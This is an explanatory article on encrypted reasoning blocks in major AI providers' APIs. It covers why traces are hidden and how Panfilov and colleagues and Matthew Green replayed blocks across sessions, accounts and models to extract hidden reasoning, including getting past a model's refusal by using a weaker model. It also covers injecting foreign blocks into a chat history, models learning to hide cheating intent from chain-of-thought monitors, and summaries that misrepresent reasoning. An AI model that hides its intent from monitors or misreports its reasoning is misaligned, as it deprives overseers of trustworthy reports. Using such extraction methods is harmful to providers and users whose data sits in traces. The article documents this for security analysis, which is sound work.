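# Encrypted reasoning in AI model APIs: how it works, how it was extracted, and how providers closed the route

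## Why providers hide a model's reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long working text, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to such models through APIs, which let a developer's program send requests to the company's servers and receive the model's output. All three companies withhold the readable trace from developers. Instead, they send an encrypted copy that only the company can decrypt, and the developer's program returns it with its next request. In the summer of 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues showed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that they could feed these encrypted copies to a weaker model from the same company and have it write out the contents. The companies have since changed their defences.

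Providers send customers a model's reasoning but encrypt it so that customers cannot read it. They do this partly because of how these models work and partly because they fear what would happen if the text were public.

### The trace and its price

In Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, a user asks the company's model, Claude, for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The example shows a few lines of working before the answer: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, so the divisor is 21. These lines are a summary of the full reasoning, which Anthropic never returns in readable form. On a hard problem, the reasoning also includes false starts, checks and abandoned approaches. OpenAI says reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

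Providers charge the same rate per token for a model's reasoning as for its answer. In an example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, o4-mini, an older model, uses 148 output tokens to tell a joke, and 128 of them are reasoning. For a current model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, so 20,000 tokens of reasoning cost a dollar. If a request reaches its token limit while the model is still reasoning, the customer pays for the reasoning but gets no answer.

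### Why the reasoning has to come back

Suppose a user asks what the weather is like in Paris today. The model doesn't have this information, so it writes some reasoning, outputs a call to a weather service with the coordinates of Paris, and stops. The developer's program runs the call, gets 16.3 °C, and sends a second request containing the result. A language model keeps no memory between requests and works only from the text in the current one. If the second request includes the question, the call and the temperature but not the reasoning, the model has to continue the task without it.

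Leaving out the earlier reasoning hardly matters for a question about the weather, but it can matter for an agent, a program in which the model makes dozens of tool calls to fix a piece of software. OpenAI reports a modest gain of about 3% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, from including the earlier reasoning with the same prompt and set-up. Anthropic goes further and requires developers to send the reasoning back within a turn that uses tools.

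A provider could store the reasoning trace and look it up when the next request arrives, and OpenAI offers this option. However, many developers use a stateless API, in which the provider keeps no conversation between requests and the client resends the history every time. Anthropic describes its customers returning the encrypted reasoning with each exchange, along with the instructions, the tool definitions and all earlier messages. This saves the provider storage and suits customers who do not want the provider to store their data.

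Some of those customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep the content of their requests after processing them. When these customers send reasoning back, OpenAI decrypts it in memory, uses it to generate the next response, and discards it without writing it to disk. The customer therefore has to store the reasoning, and a provider that wants to keep it secret has to encrypt it before sending it.

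Providers protect the trace with authenticated encryption. The provider uses a secret key to turn the trace into ciphertext, which looks like random characters to anyone without the key, and to compute a short check value called the authentication tag. When the customer sends the string back, the provider computes the tag again. If anyone has altered even one character, the tags won't match and the provider can refuse the string. This prevents customers from reading the trace or inserting edited reasoning to steer the model. Panfilov and colleagues describe the strings as authenticated encryption envelopes, though as of July 2026 no provider had published a detailed account of its scheme.

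### Protection against copying

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distill their own models, but they object when competitors distill those models. Anthropic reported campaigns of this kind in February 2026. In 2024, OpenAI had already named competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding its models' reasoning.

Reasoning traces are more useful than answers alone for training one model to copy another. A model trained only on answers has to infer the steps that led to them. With traces, ordinary training can imitate each step, including how the original model broke the problem up, what it deduced and which strategy it followed. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues collected answers and reasoning summaries from GPT-5.4 mini on 10,000 prompts, and used a separate model to write plausible traces to go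 with them. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 68.4% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, after training on the answers alone, and 76.0% after training with the reconstructed traces.

That result supports the companies' worry, because reasoning clearly helps the student. It also weakens the case for hiding traces, because Zhang and colleagues got the improvement without ever seeing a genuine one. Hiding the trace makes copying harder and presumably makes the copy worse, but a determined competitor will still learn a good deal from the answers.

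Customers pay for reasoning text they cannot inspect. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called this frustrating when OpenAI launched its o1 model. In July 2026, a customer posting as Ben_B in the thread *Gpt-5.6* on OpenAI's developer forum disputed the charge for asking a model for a single chess move. The API reported 21,064 reasoning tokens but 466,818 output tokens for the four-character move, and the customer calculated that OpenAI had billed for the larger number. OpenAI staff asked for details and escalated the case, but the claim remains unconfirmed.

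Whatever the explanation, the customer noticed only because two of OpenAI's own counters disagreed. If the reasoning count itself had been wrong, nothing in the response would have shown the error. Panfilov and colleagues were able to compare reported counts with extracted reasoning, which ordinary customers can't do. When they extracted traces for 120 programming problems, the length of the text closely tracked the reported count for most problems. They were using the counts to test their extraction, but the match would be hard to explain if the counts were badly inflated.

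### Harmful and private content

Anthropic's guide gives a different reason, "preventing misuse", for returning only summaries. Companies train their models to keep dangerous information out of answers, but they are more reluctant to train it out of the reasoning, for reasons explained later with OpenAI's monitoring argument. The reasoning can therefore contain dangerous information that the answer leaves out.

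Panfilov and colleagues found a mild example. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to consider which cars are easy to steal and why, but to output only advice for manufacturers. The visible answer did as they asked and recommended immobilisers. The extracted trace went through the weaknesses that thieves exploit. Car theft is a low-stakes case and much of this information is public, but the same gap between trace and answer could open on a more dangerous subject. Panfilov and colleagues, who are critical of encryption on most other grounds, accept that letting a model consider harmful information without divulging it seems beneficial. This looks to me​

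et a real need, with the proviso that it protects anyone only for as long as the encryption holds.

Privacy is a weaker reason. A trace may repeat names, passwords or access keys that the user typed in or that the model found in a file. Encryption hides these from a casual reader, but also from the user, who has the best claim to read them. Someone who shares a session log can delete a password from the visible text but cannot find it in the encrypted part. Users also cannot find out which of their data the model used to reach a decision, or how.

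### OpenAI's argument from monitoring

The most interesting argument for hiding the trace dates from September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model that it has since deprecated. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) sets it out in a few sentences:

1. If the trace is legible and faithful, meaning that it truly reflects how the model reached its answer, the company can read it for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user.
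2. This works only if the model can express its reasoning unaltered, so the company must not train the trace to comply with policy or to please users.
3. A trace without that training may contain things that the company does not want to put directly in front of users.
4. The company therefore keeps the trace to itself.

Later work supports the second step. OpenAI found that its reasoning models often stated in the trace that they meant to cheat on a task, and that a second language model reading the traces could flag this. But when trainers put strong pressure directly on the trace, models could learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. OpenAI now counts such monitoring among its layers of defence, according to *Reasoning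 models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

The first step is weaker. Anthropic has cautioned that nobody can be certain that a trace is legible or that it is faithful. One GPT-5 trace that Panfilov and colleagues extracted is mostly clipped fragments that a reader would struggle to follow, and they had the impression that such text was more common in OpenAI's models than in Google's or Anthropic's. A partly legible trace is still worth monitoring, but it falls short of the mind-reading that OpenAI envisaged.

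Hiding the traces also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether companies avoid the kind of training pressure that the 2024 argument warns against. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's admission that, in some training runs for recent models, the automated graders that help to set the model's reward had access to the trace. Anthropic has made the same mistake. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of its episode, so that mistake may have done little damage. But outsiders learned of these mistakes because the companies disclosed them, and had little chance of discovering them without access to the traces.

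The need for monitoring is a reason to leave the trace untrained, but not in itself a reason to hide it, since a company could publish an untrained trace with a warning. The best reason for hiding it is probably that complaints about a published trace would put pressure on the company to clean it up. OpenAI did not spell this out, and the danger is plausible but not inevitable. Anthropic itself returned full reasoning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

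### The case for opening the traces

In their August 2026 discussion, Panfilov and colleagues think that, commercial concerns aside, giving users the unredacted reasoning is better for safety. At present, a small number of people, mostly inside the companies, can check a model's reasoning. If providers showed it, all their users could check it, including people who know far more about their own field than any safety team does.

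Panfilov and colleagues found a considerable number of summaries that misrepresented the reasoning trace. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 was working on a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the summary presented an orderly derivation starting from the law of cosines. In the extracted trace, the model began by identifying the problem as a known one and giving the answer, 60, before any working. A reader of the summary would have thought the model had solved a problem whose answer it seems to have remembered. The finding was incidental, and nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the extracted text word for word, because they have no original trace to compare it with. Still, a user probably could not have caught the discrepancy from the summary alone.

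Their most practical suggestion is that providers might eventually stop encrypting the traces of older models. The commercial objection weakens with age, because a competitor gains less from copying an older model. Researchers could use the genuine traces to test whether reasoning is faithful and summaries are accurate. The objection about harmful content does not weaken in the same way, because dangerous instructions stay dangerous, so a provider would probably have to screen for them. Unencrypted traces would also do little good once hardly anyone can run the model, and OpenAI has already retired o1-preview and deprecated o1.

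Another option in the same discussion is ephemeral reasoning, where the model reasons before each output and the provider then deletes the trace without returning it. This would leave no logged traces to steal, but agents would lose the continuity they gain from their earlier reasoning, and users would be no better able to oversee the model. At a minimum, Panfilov and colleagues want providers to disclose when personal information enters a hidden trace and to state exactly which cryptographic guarantees protect it, neither of which requires revealing the reasoning.

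## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return in place of the reasoning

A developer who calls one of these companies' reasoning models receives the answer and a count of the reasoning tokens. On request, and on some models by default, the response also includes a reasoning summary, a shorter text the provider derives from the reasoning trace. The provider either keeps the trace on its servers or sends it to the developer as an unreadable string, the encrypted reasoning block, which the developer sends back.

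OpenAI returns the encrypted block in a field called `encrypted_content`, Anthropic in `signature` and Google in `thoughtSignature`. The name "signature" is slightly misleading, because a digital signature is normally used to verify a text and doesn't contain it. Anthropic describes its signature as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Google's developer guide, *Thought signatures*, refers to "encrypted representations" of the model's thought process, which leaves open whether the string holds the trace word for word.

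### OpenAI: stored on the server or sent back

In OpenAI's example of the exchange, a developer first asks the model to inspect a code repository and identify the likely bug, then sends a second request asking it to patch the bug and explain the change. The model's reasoning about the repository has to carry over to the second request, and the developer chooses how.

The response to the first request is a list of items. A message item contains the answer, and a reasoning item has an identifier and a summary field, which stays empty unless the developer asks for a summary. In one of OpenAI's examples, the answer is "The capital of France is Paris", and the four-sentence summary describes the model considering a hint of the city's charm, then settling on a direct reply. What OpenAI calls a summarizer writes this text in the first person, as if the model were thinking aloud. OpenAI offers different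 summarizers for different models, such as a detailed one for o4-mini and a concise one for its computer-use model, and the setting `auto` selects the most detailed one available. For its latest models, OpenAI may require an organisation to complete verification before it can receive summaries.

By default, OpenAI stores the response, so the second request needs only the new message and the identifier of the first response, in a field called `previous_response_id`. OpenAI's server looks up the rest, including the reasoning, so the developer never handles an encrypted block.

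A developer who doesn't want this can set `store` to `false`. OpenAI treats customers with zero data retention agreements the same way. The reasoning item then includes `encrypted_content`. The developer's program has to keep every item from the first response in its original order, add the new message at the end, and send the whole history. Developers used to request this field with the value `reasoning.encrypted_content`. As of November 2026, the API returns the field by default in stateless use and still accepts the old value, so existing programs keep working.

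Developers have had to choose between having OpenAI store the reasoning and receiving it in encrypted form. In the thread *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, on OpenAI's developer forum in July 2025, a developer reported getting an error because the API would not provide encrypted content for stored responses. The developer was using a type of background processing that required storage, but also wanted the encrypted reasoning in order to move a conversation between projects or resume it after 30 days. A customer who relies on storage can use the reasoning only while OpenAI keeps it and only where OpenAI makes it available. An encrypted copy is easier to move, which is convenient for developers but also helped people who were trying to read the reasoning.

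Developers use the `reasoning.context` setting to control how much of the old reasoning the server shows the model on the second request. A turn is everything from a user's message to the model's final reply, including any tool calls in between. With `current_turn`, the model can use its reasoning from the turn in progress but not from earlier turns. With `all_turns`, it also gets the earlier reasoning if the request includes the old reasoning items or refers to a stored response. In the repository example, `current_turn` would let the model see its earlier message naming the bug, but not the reasoning it used to find the bug and rule out other causes.

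Models released before GPT-5.6 default to `current_turn`, and the GPT-5.6 family defaults to `all_turns`. Each response shows which setting applied. If the API left out a reasoning item, the `input_transformations` field can help the developer find out why. One possible reason is `turn_boundary`, meaning the item came from an earlier turn and the model was using only reasoning from the current turn.

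A model can take in only so much text at once, so OpenAI offers compaction for long conversations. Compaction replaces the older part of the conversation with a shorter version, which appears in the history as a compaction item. The API can do this automatically or when the developer requests it.

All of this applies to the Responses API, OpenAI's newer interface. The older one, Chat Completions, still works for plain answers but does not support tool calls with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Agents built on those models therefore have to use the Responses API, which carries reasoning items.

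### Anthropic: from full text to an empty field

Anthropic has shown its customers less of the reasoning over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned the full text, Claude 4 replaced it with summaries, and from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards the text field is empty unless the developer changes a setting. Anthropic also notes that signatures are significantly longer in Claude 4 and later models than in earlier ones. The likely reason is that the earlier signatures only had to prove that Claude had produced the reasoning, while the later ones also have to contain it because the full text is no longer returned.

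Anthropic's November 2026 guide includes a request to find out why a login test fails after an hour of uptime, and to fix it. The model has a tool for editing files. After some investigation, it returns three blocks:

1. A thinking block with an empty text field and a signature. This is the reasoning.
2. A second thinking block, with its own signature and a readable note: the model has confirmed that the retry code never refreshes an expired token and is about to edit a file called auth.py.
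3. The call to the editing tool.

The note in the second block is a progress update, which some recent Claude models write between tool calls for the person watching. A setting called `display` determines whether the developer can read the note or any of the reasoning.

| `display` value | Text the developer can read | Default on |
|---|---|---|
| `summarized` | Summaries of the reasoning and of progress updates | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models |
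| `omitted` | None | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview, and all Claude 5 and later models |
| `updates` (in beta) | Summaries of progress updates only | No model |

Anthropic states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Even a progress update is a summary, normally a sentence or two, of a longer note that the model wrote. Anthropic bills for the longer note and gives it to the model when the developer sends the block back. OpenAI returns similar messages, the remarks its models make before a tool call, as ordinary visible output. Developers using GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 label these remarks `commentary` so that the model does not mistake them for a final answer.

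Under `summarized`, the developer cannot tell progress updates from summaries of reasoning, because both arrive as thinking blocks containing text. The `updates` setting leaves the reasoning blocks empty, so any text is a progress update. Sonnet 5.5 also has a `between_tools` setting, which turns off the reasoning before the first step but still returns the updates in summary form.

A separate model writes the summaries, and the model the developer called never receives them. On Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, which Anthropic says helps developers refine their prompts. With Mythos Preview, summarising starts at the first token. Anthropic says the summaries preserve the key ideas, but the tidied-up AIME solution described earlier is a reason not to treat them as transcripts.

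The main benefit of `omitted` is speed. When a response is streamed, the server normally has to send the summary before the answer. With `omitted`, it sends only the signature before the answer. The price stays the same because Anthropic charges for the full reasoning under every setting. The `thinking_tokens` field, described in Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, reports how many of the billed tokens were reasoning, since the bill is hard to estimate from the length of a summary.

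In the login bug example, the developer's program makes the edit and sends back the result with all three blocks unmodified. The server decrypts the signatures and reconstructs the original reasoning for the model. It ignores anything the program has written into an empty text field, so editing that field doesn't change the reasoning the model continues from.

Anthropic requires developers to send thinking blocks back within a turn that uses tools, but only recommends sending them all back across turns. Outside tool use, developers may omit the reasoning from earlier turns, but may not remove a block from between two that they keep. They also cannot rearrange or edit the blocks in the latest response.

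Anthropic sometimes withholds part of the reasoning for safety reasons, regardless of the display setting. It then sends a block of type `redacted_thinking`, which has an encrypted `data` field and no readable text. The program calling the API must still send this block back with the others. Anthropic warns of a common bug in which a program collects only blocks of type `thinking`, which silently drops the redacted ones and leaves a gap in the sequence.

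Several recent models may refuse to write out their reasoning in the answer, so asking them to is not a reliable workaround.

### Google: signatures attached to tool calls

Google attaches its encrypted blocks to particular parts of a response, most importantly to tool calls. In the example in Google's guide, a user asks the model to check the status of flight AA100 and, if the flight is late, to book a taxi for two hours before departure. The exchange takes three requests:

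1. The developer sends the user's question. The model returns a call to a flight-status tool, with signature A attached.
2. The developer's program runs the call and learns that the flight is delayed until noon. It sends this back along with the question, the first call and signature A. The model returns a call to a taxi-booking tool for 10 a.m., with signature B attached.
3. The program books the taxi and sends everything so far, including both signatures. The model writes its reply to the user.

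If signature A is missing from the second request, or either signature is missing from the third, a Gemini 3 model returns an error and the task stops. Google applies this rule even at the `minimal` thinking level, where the model may barely reason. Google Cloud's parallel guide, *Thought signatures*, compares the signature to a "save state" for the paused reasoning.

The API checks only the current turn, so once the user writes a new message, it no longer requires signatures A and B, although Google recommends returning them anyway. If the model makes several calls at once, such as looking up the temperature in Paris and London, only the first has a signature. A response without a tool call may have a signature in its last part. Leaving it out causes no error but may make the model perform worse. Gemini 3 Pro Image never returns an error for a missing signature.

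Google did not strictly require developers to send signatures back until Gemini 3, a change it announced in November 2025 in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*. Gemini 2.5 models return signatures only when thinking is on and the request includes descriptions of tools, according to Google's guide to thinking. Google's software libraries send the signatures back automatically, so many developers probably never notice them. Developers who write requests by hand must keep each signature in the part it arrived in and must not merge that part with another.

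By default, the only readable text Google's API returns is the final output. Setting `includeThoughts` to `true` adds what Google calls thought summaries, either as one text at the end or in instalments as the model works. Google says the thinking model generates its full thoughts and then outputs summaries. This suggests that one model does both, unlike in Anthropic's API, but Google's wording may be loose. Google charges for the full thoughts, reporting their token count in `thoughtsTokenCount`, and also charges for signatures as input when the developer sends them back.

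The flight example uses `generateContent`, a stateless interface. Google now recommends the newer Interactions API for all new projects. It stores interactions by default, according to Google's guide *Interactions API* (July 2026, when the interface was still in beta). Google keeps each interaction for 55 days for paying customers and one day for others. To continue, the developer sends a new message with a `previous_interaction_id`, and the server retrieves the history. The developer has to resend settings such as the list of tools.

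Setting `store` to `false` makes this interface stateless too, but prevents background processing and continuing by identifier. Reasoning appears as its own step in the response, and Google's *Gemini thinking* lists a signature as a required part of every such step and a summary as optional. OpenAI, by contrast, describes its encrypted field only for stateless use.

Google also plans to release its new agent features, and new models outside its main family, only on the Interactions API. Because OpenAI and Google both store conversations by default, stateless use may come mainly from customers who have a reason to avoid storage. These include customers with the most sensitive data, so encrypted blocks are unlikely to go away.

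### Readable reasoning and reasoning that lasts one turn

Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed that a provider can return reasoning as plain text and still require it back. Developers could see exactly what reasoning the model would receive with the next request. Anthropic's customers no longer have this access. The company's November 2026 list of models goes back only to the 4.5 generation, and every model on it returns a summary or nothing. People who run open-weight models on their own machines can still read the reasoning, because their own computers produce the text.

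Providers can also limit the reasoning in circulation by discarding it after each turn. OpenAI's `current_turn` does this for the model's context. Anthropic's API does something similar for older models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Haiku models up to Haiku 4.5, and Opus models before 4.5), removing the reasoning from earlier turns once the user sends a new message. Developers can keep sending the old blocks, but the server leaves them out.

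This differs from the ephemeral reasoning that Panfilov and colleagues discuss, because the developer still has the encrypted block after the model stops using it. A program that logs its conversations can therefore accumulate encrypted blocks that those conversations no longer need.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since started keeping reasoning for longer. OpenAI made this change with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic now keeps the reasoning from all earlier turns by default on Opus 4.5 and on models numbered 4.6 and higher. Developers can override either company's default. Keeping the reasoning gives agents more continuity. It can also save money, because a provider can cache the unchanged beginning of a conversation so that the model does not have to process it again.

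Old reasoning takes up space in the context window and adds to the bill. If a Claude model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning in its first turn and the user then sends ten more messages, the customer pays for 20,000 output tokens once and for the same 20,000 as input with each message. That adds up to as many as 200,000 input tokens, though caching can reduce the charge.

The following table compares the three companies' rules as their guides stood between July and November 2026.

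| Provider | Visible text | Encrypted field | Storage option | When the block must go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary, on request | `encrypted_content`, in stateless use | On by default; continue with `previous_response_id`, or set `store` to `false` | With tool results, if the developer manages the history |
| Anthropic | Summary by default up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6; on later models, on request | `signature`, or `data` in redacted blocks | The developer resends the history (Messages API) | Within a turn that uses tools |
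| Google | Summary, on request | `thoughtSignature`, or `signature` in the Interactions API | On by default in the Interactions API, for 55 days (paid) or 1 day (free); `generateContent` is stateless | With tool calls in the current turn, on Gemini 3 models |

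## How an encrypted reasoning block works and what it did not check

Much of what outsiders know about the structure of encrypted reasoning blocks comes from Matthew Green's post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (29 May 2026). Green, a cryptographer, spent a weekend investigating the blocks after he got an error about a thinking block's signature while connecting an AI agent to Claude. He could not decrypt or change the blocks, but he could take one from one conversation and send it in another, even from a different account, and the server accepted it.

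### The parts of a block

The providers don't publish the format of their blocks. OpenAI's definition of its `encrypted_content` field, quoted in the forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, covers when the API fills it in but not how the encryption works.

Green examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's blocks from the outside. The blocks got longer when the model did more reasoning, so they probably contained the reasoning. Changing any of the random-looking data caused an error, so the server had to be checking for tampering. The blocks are written in Base64, a standard way of representing bytes as ordinary characters. Anyone can decode the Base64, which exposes the layout of the block but leaves the reasoning encrypted.

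| Part | Purpose | How outsiders know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Labels the block, for example with a format version | Partly visible after undoing the Base64 |
| Key identifier | Tells the server which secret key to use | Panfilov and colleagues list it among the things a header can contain, depending on the provider |
| Nonce | A value used only once per key, so that the same text encrypts differently each time | Green inferred it from the layout |
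| Ciphertext | The encrypted reasoning | The providers document that the block carries it |
| Authentication tag | Reveals any change to the block | Green inferred it from the errors |

Green guessed that OpenAI uses Fernet, a public standard for encrypted tokens. According to a copy of the specification, *fernet spec*, a Fernet token consists of a version number (currently 128), an 8-byte timestamp, a 16-byte nonce, the ciphertext and a 32-byte authentication tag, in that order. It has no field for a key identifier.

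A sample in OpenAI's documentation, *Compact conversation*, supports his guess. It shows an encrypted compaction item that begins with `gAAAAABpM0Yj`. Those twelve characters decode to the number 128, followed by 1,764,967,971. Read as a timestamp, the second number is shortly before 9 p.m. UTC on 5 December 2025, and it exactly matches the creation time listed in the sample. This is a compaction item and not a reasoning block, so OpenAI could in principle use another format for reasoning. But in the thread *Codex App*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent Codex posted an error message that includes encrypted content starting with the same four characters.

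Anthropic's format is more complicated. The release notes for version 1.63.0 of LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to many AI providers, include the beginning of a Claude signature. It decodes to nested fields, with three small numbers (1, 1 and 2) followed by a 64-byte field. A common kind of digital signature is also 64 bytes long, but Green ran several tests on this field and found no apparent signature in it. He did not establish what the field is for.

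Green also found that the opaque fields in Anthropic's block depend on each other. Changing any of them, or replacing one with the matching field from another block, caused an error, but he could change everything else in the block. The nonces are 12 bytes long, which suggested to him that Anthropic uses AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305, two widely used methods of authenticated encryption.

### A valid block in the wrong place

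According to Panfilov and colleagues, the block keeps the reasoning confidential, protects its integrity and makes a stateless API possible. Statelessness makes misuse harder to catch because a server that keeps no record of the conversation cannot look up who received the block or where it belongs. It can use only the block, the request and its own keys to detect misuse.

Suppose Ana asks a model to fix a login bug and receives a block with its reasoning. Ben gets hold of the block and sends it in a conversation about holidays. The server checks it by recomputing the tag:

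tag = MAC(key, header, nonce, ciphertext)

MAC, short for message authentication code, is the function that produces the tag. If the server uses the same key for everyone, all four inputs are the same for Ben as for Ana, so the tag matches. The match shows that the provider made the block and that nobody has changed it since. The inputs don't include Ana's account or conversation, so the server gets the same result no matter who sends the block or where they put it.

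Authenticated encryption has a standard way to include such information as associated data, which is not encrypted but is covered by the same tamper check. Suppose the server had included Ana's account number when it made the block. When Ben sent the block, the server would run the check with his account number, and the tags would differ. The server would not need to store anything, because it already knows which account is making the request.

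Many protocols prevent replay by numbering messages and rejecting any number they have already seen. That would not work here without changes, because clients legitimately send the same block many times. If an agent makes ten requests and resends the full history each time, it sends the block from the first response nine times. The provider therefore has to distinguish a normal resend from a misplaced one, and checking that the block is genuine is not enough to do that.

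### Green's replay tests

Green tested this by resending unaltered blocks, first within the same session, then in other sessions, and finally in other accounts. Both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted them with no visible error. He could also move blocks between OpenAI models, but he reported that "the Claudes got fussy about this".

An accepted block did not prove that the model had seen the reasoning. A server might decrypt and validate a block but leave it out of the text it gives the model. OpenAI's `current_turn` setting does something like this with reasoning from earlier turns. Green therefore had to find some effect on the model's output.

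Usually there was no obvious effect, but occasionally the model's output revealed the block's contents. In Green's published example, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one session. He moved the encrypted block to a new session on a different account, and the same number appeared in the output although nothing in the new prompt asked for it. (The output also mentioned someone called Mike, whom Green could not identify.) A nine-digit number is unlikely to appear twice by chance, so this is good evidence that the model had read the block. But it is only one example, and Green did not report how often this happened.

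Green had much less success when he tried to extract secrets deliberately. He asked a model to think about sensitive data without revealing it, then moved the reasoning block to another session and asked the model to repeat the data. The model mostly followed the original instruction. Panfilov and colleagues later got around this refusal by using a weaker model to read the block. Green also measured the length of the blocks and the model's response time, both of which can reveal something about hidden reasoning without any replay.

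Green warned that if a chat service built on these APIs lets users insert structured data into the conversation history, a malicious user might add a reasoning block from somewhere else. The model could then treat the block as its own earlier thinking and behave unpredictably. Green advised developers to filter what users can insert, which would help even if the provider accepted every valid block.

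### The case for one shared key

When a block from one account passes the tamper check in another, the server must have access to the key that produced it. If every account had its own key and the server always used the key of the account making the request, the check would fail. Green concluded that each provider was probably using a single key for all customers. Panfilov and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their own experiments, which also covered Google.

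The tests do not quite prove that accounts share a key. Each account could have its own key and the replay would still work if the block's header contained a key identifier, because the server could use it to look up Ana's key when Ben sent the block. This seems less likely for OpenAI, since Fernet has no key identifier and some programs send the encrypted content back without the item's ID. It is harder to rule out for Anthropic. Whether the keys are shared or separate, the server would be decrypting one customer's reasoning in another customer's request.

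Customers can use Claude through Anthropic's own API, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex. A block from one platform was evidently supposed to work on the others, so all three must have had access to the necessary keys. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) describes a fault in January 2026 that caused signature errors, which customers could avoid by not mixing traffic between the three platforms. Anthropic fixed it within a few hours, after which only blocks produced during the fault could still cause errors on another platform.

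The evidence about OpenAI is contradictory. In *Incident Report*, Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) describe a problem with their software, LiteLLM, in February, three months before Green's post. LiteLLM spread requests across several API keys and sometimes sent a block to a different OpenAI organisation from the one it came from. The API rejected these blocks because the "organization_id did not match the target organization". Kankute et al. inferred that OpenAI encrypts each organisation's blocks with a separate key.

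The error message suggests a different explanation. The server probably decrypted the block with a key that worked for both organisations, then compared the organisation ID inside with the ID of the organisation making the request. With the wrong key, it could not have read an ID inside the block, and Fernet has no unencrypted field for one. This explanation would be consistent with Green's shared key, but it would also mean that OpenAI was already checking where at least some blocks came from.

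Other users ran into the same check. The user in *Codex App* reached a usage limit, switched from a ChatGPT login to an API key, and could no longer continue the conversation. Schmalbach, in *Chinese Codex API Resellers Have a New Problem*, cites a developer's note of 9 July 2026 that OpenAI's encrypted reasoning was tied to the account that produced it. This caused errors for resellers who spread one customer's conversation over a pool of accounts.

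Yet Green had moved an OpenAI block between accounts in May, and Panfilov and colleagues later read blocks that other people had posted online, including some from OpenAI's models. Green did not say whether his two accounts belonged to different organisations, so he may never have triggered the check. But that would not explain how Panfilov and colleagues could read strangers' blocks. OpenAI may have enforced the check only for certain products or types of account, though none of these reports shows whether it did.

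Developers had trouble finding out what was allowed. In the thread *How stateless is reasoning.encrypted_content?*, one asked whether a block from OpenAI would still work if the next request went through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, or through Microsoft's Azure. Another had posted a block and invited someone from a different organisation to try it, but nobody had accepted.

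A shared key is a risk even if nobody replays a block, because anyone who stole it could read every block encrypted with it that they could obtain. The same key would also protect the encrypted reasoning that customers with zero data retention agreements keep themselves. Green also believed that the providers did not change the key often, which would make more old blocks readable after a theft.

Sharing a key also uses up nonces faster. Green thought Anthropic's 12-byte nonces were probably a bit too short. If a provider picks nonces at random and produces *n* blocks with one key, the chance that two blocks share a nonce is roughly *n*² / 2⁹⁷. For a billion blocks it is negligible, but for a trillion it is about 1 in 160,000, which is high by cryptographic standards. With AES-GCM, a repeated nonce can reveal information about both texts and help an attacker forge a tag. There is no sign that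 this has happened, and a provider could avoid it by changing keys regularly.

### Compatibility across sessions, users and models

Panfilov and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a block can be compatible with a place other than the one it came from:

- With in- and cross-session compatibility, a user can send blocks in a different order or reuse them in another conversation.
- With cross-user compatibility, someone can use a block from another person's account.
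- With cross-model compatibility, a user can give one model's block to another model from the same provider.

Each has some legitimate use. Developers may want to shorten a conversation or start a second one from the same point. They may begin a task with an expensive model and continue with a cheaper one, and providers sometimes redirect requests to another model automatically. Cross-user compatibility is harder to justify. It might help someone who changes accounts halfway through a task, as the Codex user did, but it also lets strangers use any block they find. Panfilov and colleagues saw no clear reason why providers did not include a user or conversation identifier in the block.

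They tested cross-model compatibility in July 2026 by giving each model reasoning blocks from the others. They counted a combination as compatible only if the receiving model interacted with the reasoning, which is a stricter test than checking whether the API accepted the request.

| Provider | Models whose blocks they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Every model could use the others' blocks, except those from Fable 5 |
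| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna; GPT-5; GPT-5 mini; o4-mini | The GPT-5.6 models could use each other's blocks and those of earlier generations |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite, Robotics 1.6 | Every model could use every other model's blocks |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could use reasoning from GPT-5, but not the reverse, which would suit a customer upgrading mid-project. The three GPT-5.6 models could still exchange blocks freely, although Luna is much less capable than Sol. Google's models were the most permissive, but they had limits outside the main comparison. For instance, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did not respond to blocks from the older 2.5 models.

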